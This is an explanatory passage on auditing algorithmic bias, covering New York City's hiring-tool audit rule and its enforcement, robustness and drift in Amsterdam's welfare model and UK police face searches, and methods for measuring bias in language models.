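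Suppose a vendor adds the hypothetical employer's 1,200 applications to 48,800 from other clients, where the tool recommends 45% of both groups. In the pooled data, Group B's selection rate is 44.7% and the ratio is 0.99. The employer can publish that ratio even though its own is 0.69. The pymetrics study found the same problem in real data.

Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an employer's own data its audit contained. They also found what they call "silent duplicates", identical results that appear more than once without explanation. Audits of HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some underlying analyses. Pooling of employers' data could be an innocent explanation, but an applicant to JetBlue couldn't tell whose applications the figures described.

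If there are too few real records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data instead. The term is confusing here because statistical significance describes a particular gap between groups, not a dataset. DCWP has set no standard for it and leaves the decision to the auditor. Its only requirement for the test data is that the summary explain where they came from.

About 16% of the reports used test data. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores are unrelated to sex or race, so with enough of them every ratio will be close to 1, whatever the tool does to real applicants. In another case, the test data produced exactly equal selection rates for every group.

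DCWP's guidance also suggests test data for employers that don't collect applicants' demographic data. This creates a poor incentive, because an employer could qualify for the easiest kind of audit to pass by no longer asking applicants about race.

The city should first amend the rule to require separate results for each employer and type of job wherever there is enough data. Pooled figures could appear beside them, with the employer's share of the pooled records. The rule should also replace "statistically significant" with a requirement for statistical power. For example, it might allow test data only if the real records would have less than an 80% chance of detecting a ratio of 0.69. A sensible minimum for test data would be to require the auditor to run realistic applications through the actual tool.

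Better documentation would help outsiders check the results. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date the tool was first used in 86% of the audits, although the law requires it. They also could not find the type of job in 62%, though the law does not require that information. Some published selection rates did not match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table. They recommend a standard machine-readable format that includes the tool's version number and the dates of the data.

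### How much the missing group data could matter

In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex. In several audits, people with this information missing far outnumbered those who had provided it. The rule requires the auditor to report how many people were left out of the calculation for this reason, but not how many of them the tool selected. It does not allow auditors to use proxy estimates in place of the missing data.

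Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far the missing answers could move each ratio. Suppose a group has $a_{app}$ known applicants, of whom the tool selected $a_{sel}$, and $x$ people left the question blank. If all the blanks belonged to this group, its selection rate would be somewhere in this range:

$$\frac{a_{sel}}{a_{app}+x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{a_{sel}+x}{a_{app}+x}$$

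The left side is the selection rate if the tool rejected everyone who left the question blank, and the right side is the rate if it selected them all. Dividing both sides by the most selected group's rate gives the range for the impact ratio.

In the earlier example of missing answers, the hypothetical employer's tool recommended 50 of the 160 applicants known to be in group B and 45% of those known to be in group A. Another 240 people left the form blank.

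1. If all 240 were in group B and the tool rejected them, group B's rate would be 50/400, or 12.5%. The ratio would be 0.28.
2. If all 240 were in group B and the tool recommended them, the rate would be 290/400, or 72.5%. The ratio would be 1.61.
3. If the blanks followed the same pattern as the known applicants, 40 of them would be in group B. The ratio would then be between 50/200 divided by 45%, which is 0.56, and 90/200 divided by 45%, which is 1.00.

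Under the first assumption, that all the missing people belong to the group in question, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.80, compared with 28% under the proportional assumption. Gerchick and colleagues prefer the wider ranges because they read earlier research as suggesting that people who don't answer rarely resemble those who do.

Neither percentage estimates how many tools fail the four-fifths rule. Even if a group's known ratio is exactly 1, the lower limit drops below 0.80 once the number of blank responses exceeds a quarter of the group's known applicants. The 70% therefore mostly reflects how many people left the question blank and how small some groups are. That uncertainty is still a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a published ratio to show that a tool is fair.

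The wider ranges also include impossible cases. The hypothetical tool recommended 102 of the 240 people who left the form blank, so it can't have recommended all or none of them. Outsiders usually can't rule out such cases, because the summaries don't have to include the number of these people the tool recommended. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to publish that number and calculate the resulting ranges themselves.

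That amendment would take little effort but wouldn't help much. Using the 102 recommendations gives the earlier range of 0.33–1.51, which still doesn't show which group the tool favours. The rule should therefore also require employers to ask every applicant and report the share who answer, while leaving applicants free to decline.

Some companies described their results much more confidently than these data justify. The dashboard for one audit based entirely on test data labeled every result a green "clear." Another auditor gave tools a "pass" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. They recommend written guidelines for how auditors reach an overall conclusion.

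### Why a missing audit does not prove a violation

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students acted as job seekers and searched the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. They cite an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, though such software doesn't always include a tool that the law covers.

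The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If one employer bases 60% of its decision on a tool's score and 40% on an interview, and another uses the same tool but weights the two equally, only the first needs an audit. Applicants can't see the weights, so they can't tell whether the second employer is breaking the law.

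Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one. The employer may have no hiring tool, may not have heard of the law, or may be waiting for an auditor. It may also have put the audit on an obscure page, or commissioned one and decided not to publish it.

Employers with bad results have a reason to choose the last option. The maximum penalty is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. An audit with a ratio of 0.50 could be useful evidence for an applicant's lawyer. The published audits may therefore come disproportionately from employers with good results, so readers can't use their ratios to judge how hiring tools in the city perform overall.

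The research institute Data & Society objected in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that the definition in the draft rule covered too few tools. The final rule also doesn't apply when an employer uses software to search a CV database or to invite people to apply, so the audit doesn't cover any disparity at that stage.

The most useful amendment would be to cover any tool whose output affects who advances, however much weight the employer says it gives that output. This would include some tools with little influence, but employers could no longer avoid an audit by changing how they describe their process. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend that employers register an audit with the city before they use a tool, and that the city publish all audits in one place. They found that some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web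 address, and one report disappeared before the researchers could save it. Of the 25 reports they found from 2023, only 13 were followed by a new report in 2024. With a public register, the city could ask employers with no new report whether they had stopped using the tool or skipped the audit.

### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

The New York State Comptroller examined how the city enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025 as report 2024-N-6. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives a detailed account. They write for DCI, the firm behind most of the ratios above 1, so they have an interest in how the city enforces the law.

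DCWP reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and identified one potential problem. The state auditors reviewed the same companies and identified 17, which concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. These potential violations are unproven, and one company could account for several, but the gap suggests that the city's review was not thorough. According to DLA Piper, DCWP did not use its formal workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both.

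All 32 companies came from lists of employers that had published an audit, so the review couldn't find employers that should have published one and hadn't. The city relied mainly on complaints to find those employers. It received only two complaints about hiring tools in the period, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026).

The small number of complaints is weak evidence that employers were following the law. When the state auditors called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Applicants may also be unaware that a tool assessed them, especially if the employer never sent the required notice.

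DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It agreed to adopt ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, checks on whether companies repeat their audits each year, and more interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the state auditors had found.

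The accepted changes should improve how the city handles the cases it already knows about. The rejected ones matter more for employers that publish nothing, because DCWP would have to look for those employers itself. Wright and colleagues say the law gives DCWP no power to investigate proactively, but according to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that DCWP has this power and rarely uses it. An explicit power to demand a list of an employer's tools and the weight each one carries would settle the disagreement.

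### Changes in 2026

DCWP has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, and a new division for research and data analysis. The law firm expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine has also stressed enforcing existing laws as part of the city's approach to AI. These changes suggest a more active department, but they don't yet show that it checks bias audits more carefully.

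The metric and the data rules have apparently not changed. In August 2026, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's public page on the law, mentioned no new amendment. A bill introduced in the city council in May would create an office to oversee AI, which, according to Hoodline, would run an online complaint portal, inform the public and recommend enforcement action. The office could help with the complaints that never reached the department, but the scoring rate would still use the median, and employers could still publish pooled ratios.

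DCWP could fix many of these faults without the council. The median, the 2% exclusion, the conditions for pooled and test data, and the narrow definition of a covered tool all come from its own rule. The council would probably have to change the law to add a pass mark or a duty to act on a bad result.

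## Whether a result holds for another place, population or period

New York City lets an employer rely on one bias audit for a year, even if most of the data came from other employers. This makes sense only if a disparity stays about the same across employers and from year to year. An auditor can check whether it does. A tool's robustness is how little its accuracy and disparities change when the inputs, population, threshold or date change.

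### Ways to measure robustness

Suppose the hypothetical employer opens an office in a city where many qualified people in group B trained abroad, and the CV reader often misreads foreign qualifications. In this city, 40% of group B's applicants are qualified, up from 30%, but the tool recommends only 60% of those qualified applicants, down from 80%. If nothing else changes, the tool's overall accuracy falls only from 85.3% to 83.8%, while worst-group accuracy (the lowest accuracy for any group) falls from 85% to 78%.

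An auditor can also compute the same disparity on test data and on live data and report the change. That change needs its own confidence interval, because chance affects both figures.

Another measure is how often small changes to the input alter the decision. The auditor might save each CV in a different file format and count the decisions that change. If 4% change in group A and 10% in group B, group B's results depend more on details that have nothing to do with the job. For a language model, the auditor would also vary the wording of the prompt. *Face Recognition*, by NIST's Grother (2026), describes a "capture envelope", the range of conditions in which face recognition software should work. Grother's examples include a head turned so far to one side that the software misses more true matches and also wrongly matches different people more often.

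Finally, a drift statistic follows a disparity over time and triggers an alarm when it passes a level chosen in advance.

### How an unchanged tool can cross the four-fifths line

The hypothetical tool originally recommended 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones. If a share $p$ of a group is qualified, the group's selection rate is

$$0.8p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.7p$$

The table shows what happens when the same tool assesses different applicants.

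| Applicants | Qualified (A and B) | Selected (A and B) | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% and 30% | 45% and 31% | 0.69 |
| More of group B qualified | 50% and 40% | 45% and 38% | 0.84 |
| Fewer of group A qualified | 40% and 30% | 38% and 31% | 0.82 |
| More of group B qualified, but CVs misread | 50% and 40% | 45% and 30% | 0.67 |

With the same software, the tool passes the four-fifths rule in two of the new situations. When fewer of group A's applicants are qualified, the ratio improves without any change in group B's results.

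Comparing a pass with a fail can exaggerate the change. If the employer receives 1,000 and 200 applications each half-year, the difference between 0.69 in one half-year and 0.84 in another is only 1.38 standard errors on the logarithmic scale, so chance could explain it.

A small change in the threshold can also move a tool's impact ratio across the 0.8 line. In the earlier example, men's scores average 60 and women's 57, with a standard deviation of 10. A threshold of 57 gives an impact ratio of 0.81, and a threshold of 58 gives 0.79.

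Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, prove the general result behind the table. They assume that base rates change, but that the distribution of the tool's inputs stays the same among qualified members of each group, and also among unqualified members. Each group's error rates then stay the same, so a tool that had equal error rates across groups in testing will keep them in use. Selection rates and precision generally change. A useful tool can have equal selection rates before and after a shift only if the changes in base rates happen to alter every group's selection rate by the same amount. For the hypothetical tool, both groups' base rates would have to move by the same number of percentage points.

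This is a good reason to prefer error rates when an agency expects base rates to change. But the guarantee depends on the assumption, which fails when the tool misreads foreign qualifications, and Group B's false negative rate then rises from 20% to 40%.

The same assumption would let an auditor estimate base rates in a new population without knowing who is qualified. If the tool recommends 38% of group B, the formula correctly gives a base rate of (38 − 10)/70, or 40%. With the misread CVs, the tool recommends 30%, and the formula gives 29% although the true figure is still 40%. The auditor would attribute the lower recommendation rate to a shortage of qualified applicants when the cause is a fault in the CV reader. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that impossibility theorems limit what anyone can learn about fairness without labelled outcomes.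 It would therefore be worth paying experts to grade a sample of CVs in the new city.

Some researchers try to build robustness into the tool. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) defines fairness as stability and describes training a model so that its fairness guarantees hold for any mix of groups. This training would help if group B's share of applicants doubled, but not if applicants listed qualifications that the CV reader could not interpret.

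### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam built Smart Check to choose which welfare applications staff should investigate. The model used 15 features to score each application and flagged any that scored above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city ran the journalists' tests on its own data and gave them the totals.

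The first model learned from past investigations. The city tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
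| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not merit investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it decided to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It changed the weight of past cases and retrained the model. Among applicants with non-Western nationalities, it gave less weight to those who had merited investigation and more to those who had not, and it did the reverse for Western nationalities. The first model had wrongly flagged non-Western applicants almost twice as often as Western ones. Retraining nearly eliminated that gap but widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

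In mid-2023 the city used the retrained model on all incoming applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. It was about as good as the old process at finding applications that merited investigation. The city shelved the project that November.

Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was too low. A higher threshold would have produced fewer flags. More than half of the training cases had merited investigation, but the old process flagged only about 7% of the wider population. If the first model had kept its error rates in a population where 7% merited investigation, about 90% of its flags would have been wrong.

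The reversal is harder to explain. The table implies that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones merited investigation. A model that wrongly flagged an equal share of all applicants in both groups would have had a false positive rate about 1.3 times as high for non-Dutch applicants. If those rates had stayed the same in the pilot and only 7% of each group had merited investigation, the model would have wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, but the opposite happened. Lower base rates alone therefore probably don't explain the reversal. The applications or the investigators' judgements may have changed in other ways, and chance may have contributed, since the pilot lasted only a few months.

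The city's *Researchworthiness* entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register still contains the claim that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. It marks the system as out of use but does not mention the pilot's results. A published fairness claim should therefore include the date and source of the data behind it.

### Thresholds in the UK police's face searches

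UK police use Cognitec software to compare photos of unknown people, often from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photos in the Police National Database. Officers then check the possible matches it returns. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software.

The test used photos of 401 people recruited from acting agencies and the police cadets. It also used about 180,000 custody photos, divided roughly equally by sex and between three ethnic groups. In 3,914 searches, the person was not in the database, so any match above the threshold was false. The table shows how often those searches produced a false match. The last column comes from 3,513 other searches, in which the person was in the database.

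| Threshold | Asian | Black | White | Black women | Correct match found, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.9% |
| 0.85 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 97.4% |
| 0.80 | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% | 9.9% | 99.0% |
| 0.75 | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% | 38.5% | 99.5% |
| 0.70 | 43.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% | 71.6% | 99.8% |

Someone could use this test to describe the software as free of racial disparity in false matches at a threshold of 0.90, or as severely biased at 0.80. The apparent disparity also depends on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. When the threshold is lowered from 0.80 to 0.70, the gap between the false match rates for Black and white people grows from about 5 to 39 percentage points, while the ratio falls from over 100 to about 4. The higher ratio is unreliable because the standard error of the white rate at 0.80 is as large as the rate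 itself, as one would expect if a single white person accounted for all the false matches among white people.

Some disparities remain at a threshold of 0.90, where the software found the correct match for 98% of Asian people, 91% of white people and 87% of Black people.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) does not give the threshold that police use, but puts the chance of finding a correct match at over 99%. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that level only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps in false matches are large. The government has bought a replacement that it says police can use at settings with "no significant demographic variation". An auditor should ask whether police use those settings, and how large a gap the test could have detected. The laboratory's criteria count a system as equitable if the differences are not statistically significant, and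 a test with few subjects is less likely to find a significant difference.

The mix of people in the search photos also affects the results. The National Physical Laboratory recalculated who would appear as the top false match at a threshold of 0.70. With equal numbers of searches for each group, Black women made up 37% of these matches and white men 4%. When the searches reflected police arrest numbers, the shares were 9% and 29%. The laboratory concludes that this mix can matter more than the algorithm's bias. That is true of the totals, but Black women were still heavily over-represented, making up 9% of the false matches and only 1% of the arrests used in the calculation.

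These figures measure what the software returns, before officers review it. The test also used mostly good photos, so its rates may not hold for blurred CCTV images.

Police were using an old version of the software, which Cognitec released in 2020 and has updated several times since, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The Home Office commissioned the test in winter 2023 and published the results in December 2025. The regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias until the week before, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

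### The effect of the database

Many face search programs compare the search photo with each database photo separately. For these programs, a formula from NIST (2022) shows why a false match rate depends on the database. If people match falsely only within their own group, the chance that a search produces at least one false match is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

Here $f$ is the chance that photos of two different people from the group match, and $n$ is the number of people from that group in the database. In an example from NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, last updated in December 2025, the database contains 20,000 women and 80,000 men. If $f$ is 1 in 100,000 for women and 1 in 10 million for men, 18% of searches for women produce a false match, compared with 0.8% of searches for men. If the police added another 20,000 women, the rate for women would rise to 33% with the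 same software and threshold.

The Police National Database is about 100 times larger than the one in the UK test, so false match rates in real use could be much higher at the same threshold. But NIST notes that some programs keep the rate steady as the database grows, so only a test on a database of realistic size would show whether the rates are higher.

NIST warns readers not to apply the false match rates from its search tests to other databases. The tests use border photos of about 350,000 people and search photos of about 654,000. One algorithm produced false matches for East Asian women about 200 times as often as for East European women. For another, the rate was at most three times that of East European women, so the choice of supplier can make a large difference. Part of the 200-fold gap comes from the database, which contains 3.4 times as many East Asian women as East European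 women. Dividing each rate by the number of people in the group reduces the gap to about 60-fold. The same calculation widens the gap for West African women, who are the smallest group in the database.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* covers software that compares just two photos. It sets one threshold for each algorithm so that, overall, 3 in 100,000 comparisons of different people match falsely. It then reports the worst group's false match rate as a multiple of the best group's. An average rate can hide large differences between groups. For one algorithm in Grother's June 2026 talk, the false match rate among men aged 20 to 35 was about 1 in 24,000 for those born in Poland and 1 in 1,550 for those born in Ghana.

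NIST recommends setting the threshold for whichever group has the highest false match rate. This protects that group from false matches, but the system also misses more true matches, as happened in the UK test at a threshold of 0.90.

### Changes over time

A disparity can change even if an organisation keeps the same model, threshold and location. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, studied 1.74 million operations at US veterans' hospitals. They trained models on data from 2013 to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, then compared results by race and sex every quarter from 2014 to 2023. The gaps between groups changed over time, both for the original models and for versions the researchers updated.

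The updates were meant to keep the predictions accurate for patients as a whole. They sometimes restored fairness after it had drifted, and sometimes widened the gaps. An organisation therefore can't assume that retraining its model also deals with bias. The gaps were harder to measure for small groups. Women were only 7.6% of the patients in 2013, so their initial results had wide confidence intervals even in this large dataset.

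An auditor can sometimes predict the direction of drift without inspecting the model. *Fairness Drift* (2026) examines property valuations that stay fixed while the market moves. Suppose a system correctly values two homes at $100,000, and prices then rise by 20% in one neighbourhood and 5% in the other. The valuations are now 83% and 95% of the new prices, so the system overvalues the second home relative to the first.

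To check whether an update reduced a disparity, Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, compare the updated model with the original on the same labelled cases, so that a change in the population isn't mistaken for an improvement. They also want auditors to set a minimum size for the reduction, and to report each group's performance separately, because a gap can shrink when the model gets worse for the group it used to serve best.

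### Setting an alarm

A common drift statistic is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which adds up small excesses that would look harmless one at a time:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + g_t - g_0 - k)$$

Here $g_t$ is the gap in month $t$, $g_0$ is the expected gap, and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. Suppose the expected gap in selection rates is 8 points, the allowance is 2 points and the alarm level is 12. Monthly gaps of 9, 12, 14, 13 and 15 points give sums of 0, 2, 6, 9 and 14, so the alarm goes off in the fifth month.

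The settings have to suit the amount of data. The hypothetical employer gets about 33 applications a month from group B, so chance alone typically moves its monthly gap by about 9 points. With these settings, the employer would get a false alarm about every nine months. A vendor with 100 times as many applications would almost never get one. A higher alarm level would reduce false alarms but detect real changes later. *KAISEN* (2026), which applies the method to medical risk models, therefore reports both the average time between false alarms and the detection delay.

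*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tested such an alarm on 21 combinations of model and dataset, with a disparity limit of 0.1. The alarm flagged nine almost immediately, because an earlier correction had never brought them below the limit. It flagged another five after seven or eight steps of a simulated shift, and never flagged the remaining seven. One of those seven reached a disparity of about 0.13, but not for long enough to trigger the alarm. An agency that considers any breach serious should therefore set a separate limit for single results.

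### What an auditor can ask for

An auditor can first ask for the range of conditions under which a reported figure should hold. The hypothetical employer might state that its impact ratio of 0.69 applies to scoring model 4.2 with a threshold of 60, when 45–55% of group A's applicants and 25–35% of group B's are qualified. Even if the error rates stayed the same, the ratio could vary from 0.57 to 0.83 under those conditions. Readers would learn much more from a published range than from the single figure.

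The auditor can also ask for repeated measurement, and for a list of events that require a new test before the next scheduled one:

- The vendor changes the model or the CV reader.
- The employer changes the threshold, or starts using the tool for another type of job or in another place.
- The applicants no longer fit the stated range.
- The drift statistic reaches its alarm level.
- The employer changes how it records outcomes, for example with a new form for managers' ratings.

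The second event would have applied to OxRec, because the Dutch services used its Swedish formula on a different population. A new test should include live data, because Smart Check's disparity reversed only after the city began using the retrained model on new applications.

Repeated measurement costs money and can produce weak evidence. If the hypothetical tool's true ratio is 0.69, the employer has a 96% chance of finding a significant gap with six months of applications, about 74% with three months and about 31% with one. Frequent checks also require the employer to keep collecting data on applicants' groups, which increases the privacy risk. An annual audit is cheaper and has more data, but it can miss a change for almost a year. Amsterdam was able to end its project within months because it was measuring results during the pilot. According to *Fairness Drift*, courts have ordered schedules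 ranging from a single validation of a new score to compliance reports every four months.

The most sensible compromise is to keep the independent annual audit and add cheaper checks between audits. Once the employer has matched its decision log to the monitoring form, it can recalculate selection rates each month with little work. Expert grading costs more, so the employer could save it for the annual audit and the events on the list. The employer should publish every test result, since a vendor that can repeat a test privately will eventually get a flattering ratio by chance. An agency that makes decisions about detention or benefits should pay for full tests more often, because a few bad months can do serious harm.

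## Measuring bias in language models

The tools described so far produce outputs an auditor can count, such as recommendations, risk labels or possible matches, whereas a language model produces text. Suppose the hypothetical employer adds a language model that writes a short summary of each CV for recruiters. It might write that one applicant "led a team of six" and that another, with identical experience, "worked with a team of six". The model hasn't rejected anyone, so there is no selection rate to compare, but a recruiter may well prefer the first applicant.

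Error rates don't suit generated text, because they need a correct answer and a CV can be summarised accurately in many ways. People can type anything into a chatbot, so there is no fixed population of cases and the auditor has to choose which prompts to test. The same prompt can produce different text on each run, and a vendor can replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Researchers can convert text into countable data in several ways, and the method they choose can determine which group appears to be disadvantaged.

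### Questions that invite a stereotype

Many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) describe a situation but leave out the information needed to answer. BBQ, a widely cited one, works roughly like this:

1. The prompt introduces two people from different groups. For example, an older and a younger colleague join a video call, and one of them can't get the sound to work.
2. The model has to choose who it was. The options are the older colleague, the younger one and "can't tell".
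3. The analyst counts how often the model picks the person who fits the stereotype. A model that always answers "can't tell" gets a score of zero.

In *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) ran versions of BBQ and nine other tests on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On questions about gender and occupation, all ten models scored within 0.01 of zero on BBQ. This shows that recent models usually answer such questions neutrally, but it provides little evidence of what they do when a neutral answer isn't available.

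In another of the tests, models had to pick between two equally good candidates. They favoured women overall. In a version about social class, they picked the working-class candidate 273 times out of 278. But when the same models wrote free descriptions of imaginary people, the text leaned towards male stereotypes about jobs. An auditor could therefore report a bias for or against women in the same models, depending on the test format.

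Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose on every gender question in the hiring test. Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals as a separate outcome. Counting them as unbiased answers would reward a model for not answering, although refusing may well have been right in this case.

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that models looked almost consistently unbiased when they judged one group at a time, but showed strong stereotyped preferences when they had to compare groups. Having the models reason step by step before answering made those preferences stronger.

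Open-ended questions don't limit a model to fixed answers, but the responses are harder to score. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) offers a set of these questions that people have checked for realism and quality. A response such as "society typically associates nursing with women" mentions a stereotype without necessarily endorsing it, and a scoring method can easily misclassify one as the other.

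### Prompts that differ only in a name

A paired-prompt test applies the counterfactual test described earlier to a language model. In hiring studies, researchers usually change the name on a CV, and they send each version to the model in a separate request.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models for racial bias in hiring. They took about 6,000 real US advertisements for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, giving 24,024 pairs per model. In each pair, one applicant had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. The model answered "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a phone interview.

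Only pairs with different answers reveal anything about the gap. GPT-3.5, the one model from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap is the difference between these numbers divided by all the pairs, or 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain it:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(|953-443|-1)^2}{953+443} \approx 186$$

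Here $b$ and $c$ are the two counts, and any result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Nine of the 13 newer models favoured Black names over white names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and the other four had no clear gap.

A small gap between groups can hide many changed decisions, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, favoured Black names by 3.0 points, but changing the name altered its answer in 15% of pairs, in both directions. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with race. An auditor could check by swapping one white name for another and counting how many answers change.

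The study used one prompt, and the job advertisements contained only the firm, title, location and date. A recruiter would normally give a model much more information. The reported reversal between model generations also rests on a single older model. A name is also only one way to indicate someone's group. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), Tonneau and colleagues sent models 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed the answers in ways that only partly overlapped, with both the size and the direction of the measured bias depending on the cue.

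### Tests inside a real task

Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, tested language models on several steps of a recruiter's work, using the same applicants for each step. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 sample CVs, covering two sexes and six ethnic groups. A name also signals education and income, so they added other cues, such as pronouns and memberships. Five models then estimated a salary, listed suitable jobs and wrote a short recommendation, acting once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert.

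The men's versions received higher average salary estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 1.0% to 2.8%. The job lists differed much less clearly, tilting only slightly towards managerial jobs for men. The recommendations described women with more words for warmth and fewer for agency, such as "decisive". An auditor who checked only the job lists would have found little difference between the men's and women's versions.

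The CVs in the salary test described men and women in different stereotyped words, so sex alone did not account for the gap in the models' estimates. When the researchers repeated the test on 300 CVs with identical wording, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it explained roughly a third to three-fifths of the original gap. The models were fairly old and included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini.

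These results don't necessarily contradict those of Gao and colleagues, who found that most newer models favoured women for phone interviews. In their study, a DeepSeek model favoured women by 2.1 points, while in the other study a DeepSeek model, possibly a different version, suggested higher salaries for men. The same company's models could favour women for interviews and still suggest paying them less.

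Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates. An employer that tests its instructions on CVs without such context could therefore wrongly conclude that they will work in practice.

### Scoring by another model

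People can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so researchers often use a second language model as the scorer. They write a rule for what counts as bias, give the scorer each answer and the rule, and count the labels it returns.

Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, used three models to score about 8,000 answers to questions about stereotypes. Each answer contained a forced choice and a written explanation. The choice matched the stereotype in 61% of the answers, but the models scored the explanation as endorsing it in only 33%. They warn against treating these rates as two measures of the same thing, because a forced choice doesn't necessarily express agreement. An auditor still has to decide which rate to report.

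Two people also labeled a small sample chosen for its difficulty. The scorers' majority label for the explanations matched the people's final label 76% of the time, and 91% when all three scorers agreed. The scorers are probably more accurate on ordinary answers.

Scoring errors can hide a disparity or create one. Suppose the employer's tool leaves out leadership experience in 10% of the summaries for men and 20% of those for women. The scorer catches 80% of these omissions and wrongly flags 10% of the complete summaries. It will flag 17% of the men's summaries and 24% of the women's, so a gap of 10 points looks like 7. If the auditor knows the scorer's error rates from a human check, the true rate is

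$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate} - \text{false alarm rate}}$$

For women this gives (24 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 20%, as it should.

The correction needs separate error rates for each group. Suppose the true omission rate is 10% for both sexes, but the scorer wrongly flags 15% of the women's complete summaries because it interprets the same phrase differently beside a woman's name. The scorer will flag 21.5% of the women's summaries and 17% of the men's, although the tool treated both sexes equally.

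A scorer's good record on another task is weak evidence that it can recognise bias. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 scoring models on three general benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on one and 19th on another, and ten of the 21 models shifted at least four places between benchmarks. The paper recommends validating a scorer on at least two benchmarks. For a bias audit, a sample of the actual summaries with human labels would be more useful than those benchmarks.

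### What a benchmark score predicts

An agency choosing between models might pick the one with the lowest bias score. The evidence gives little support for this.

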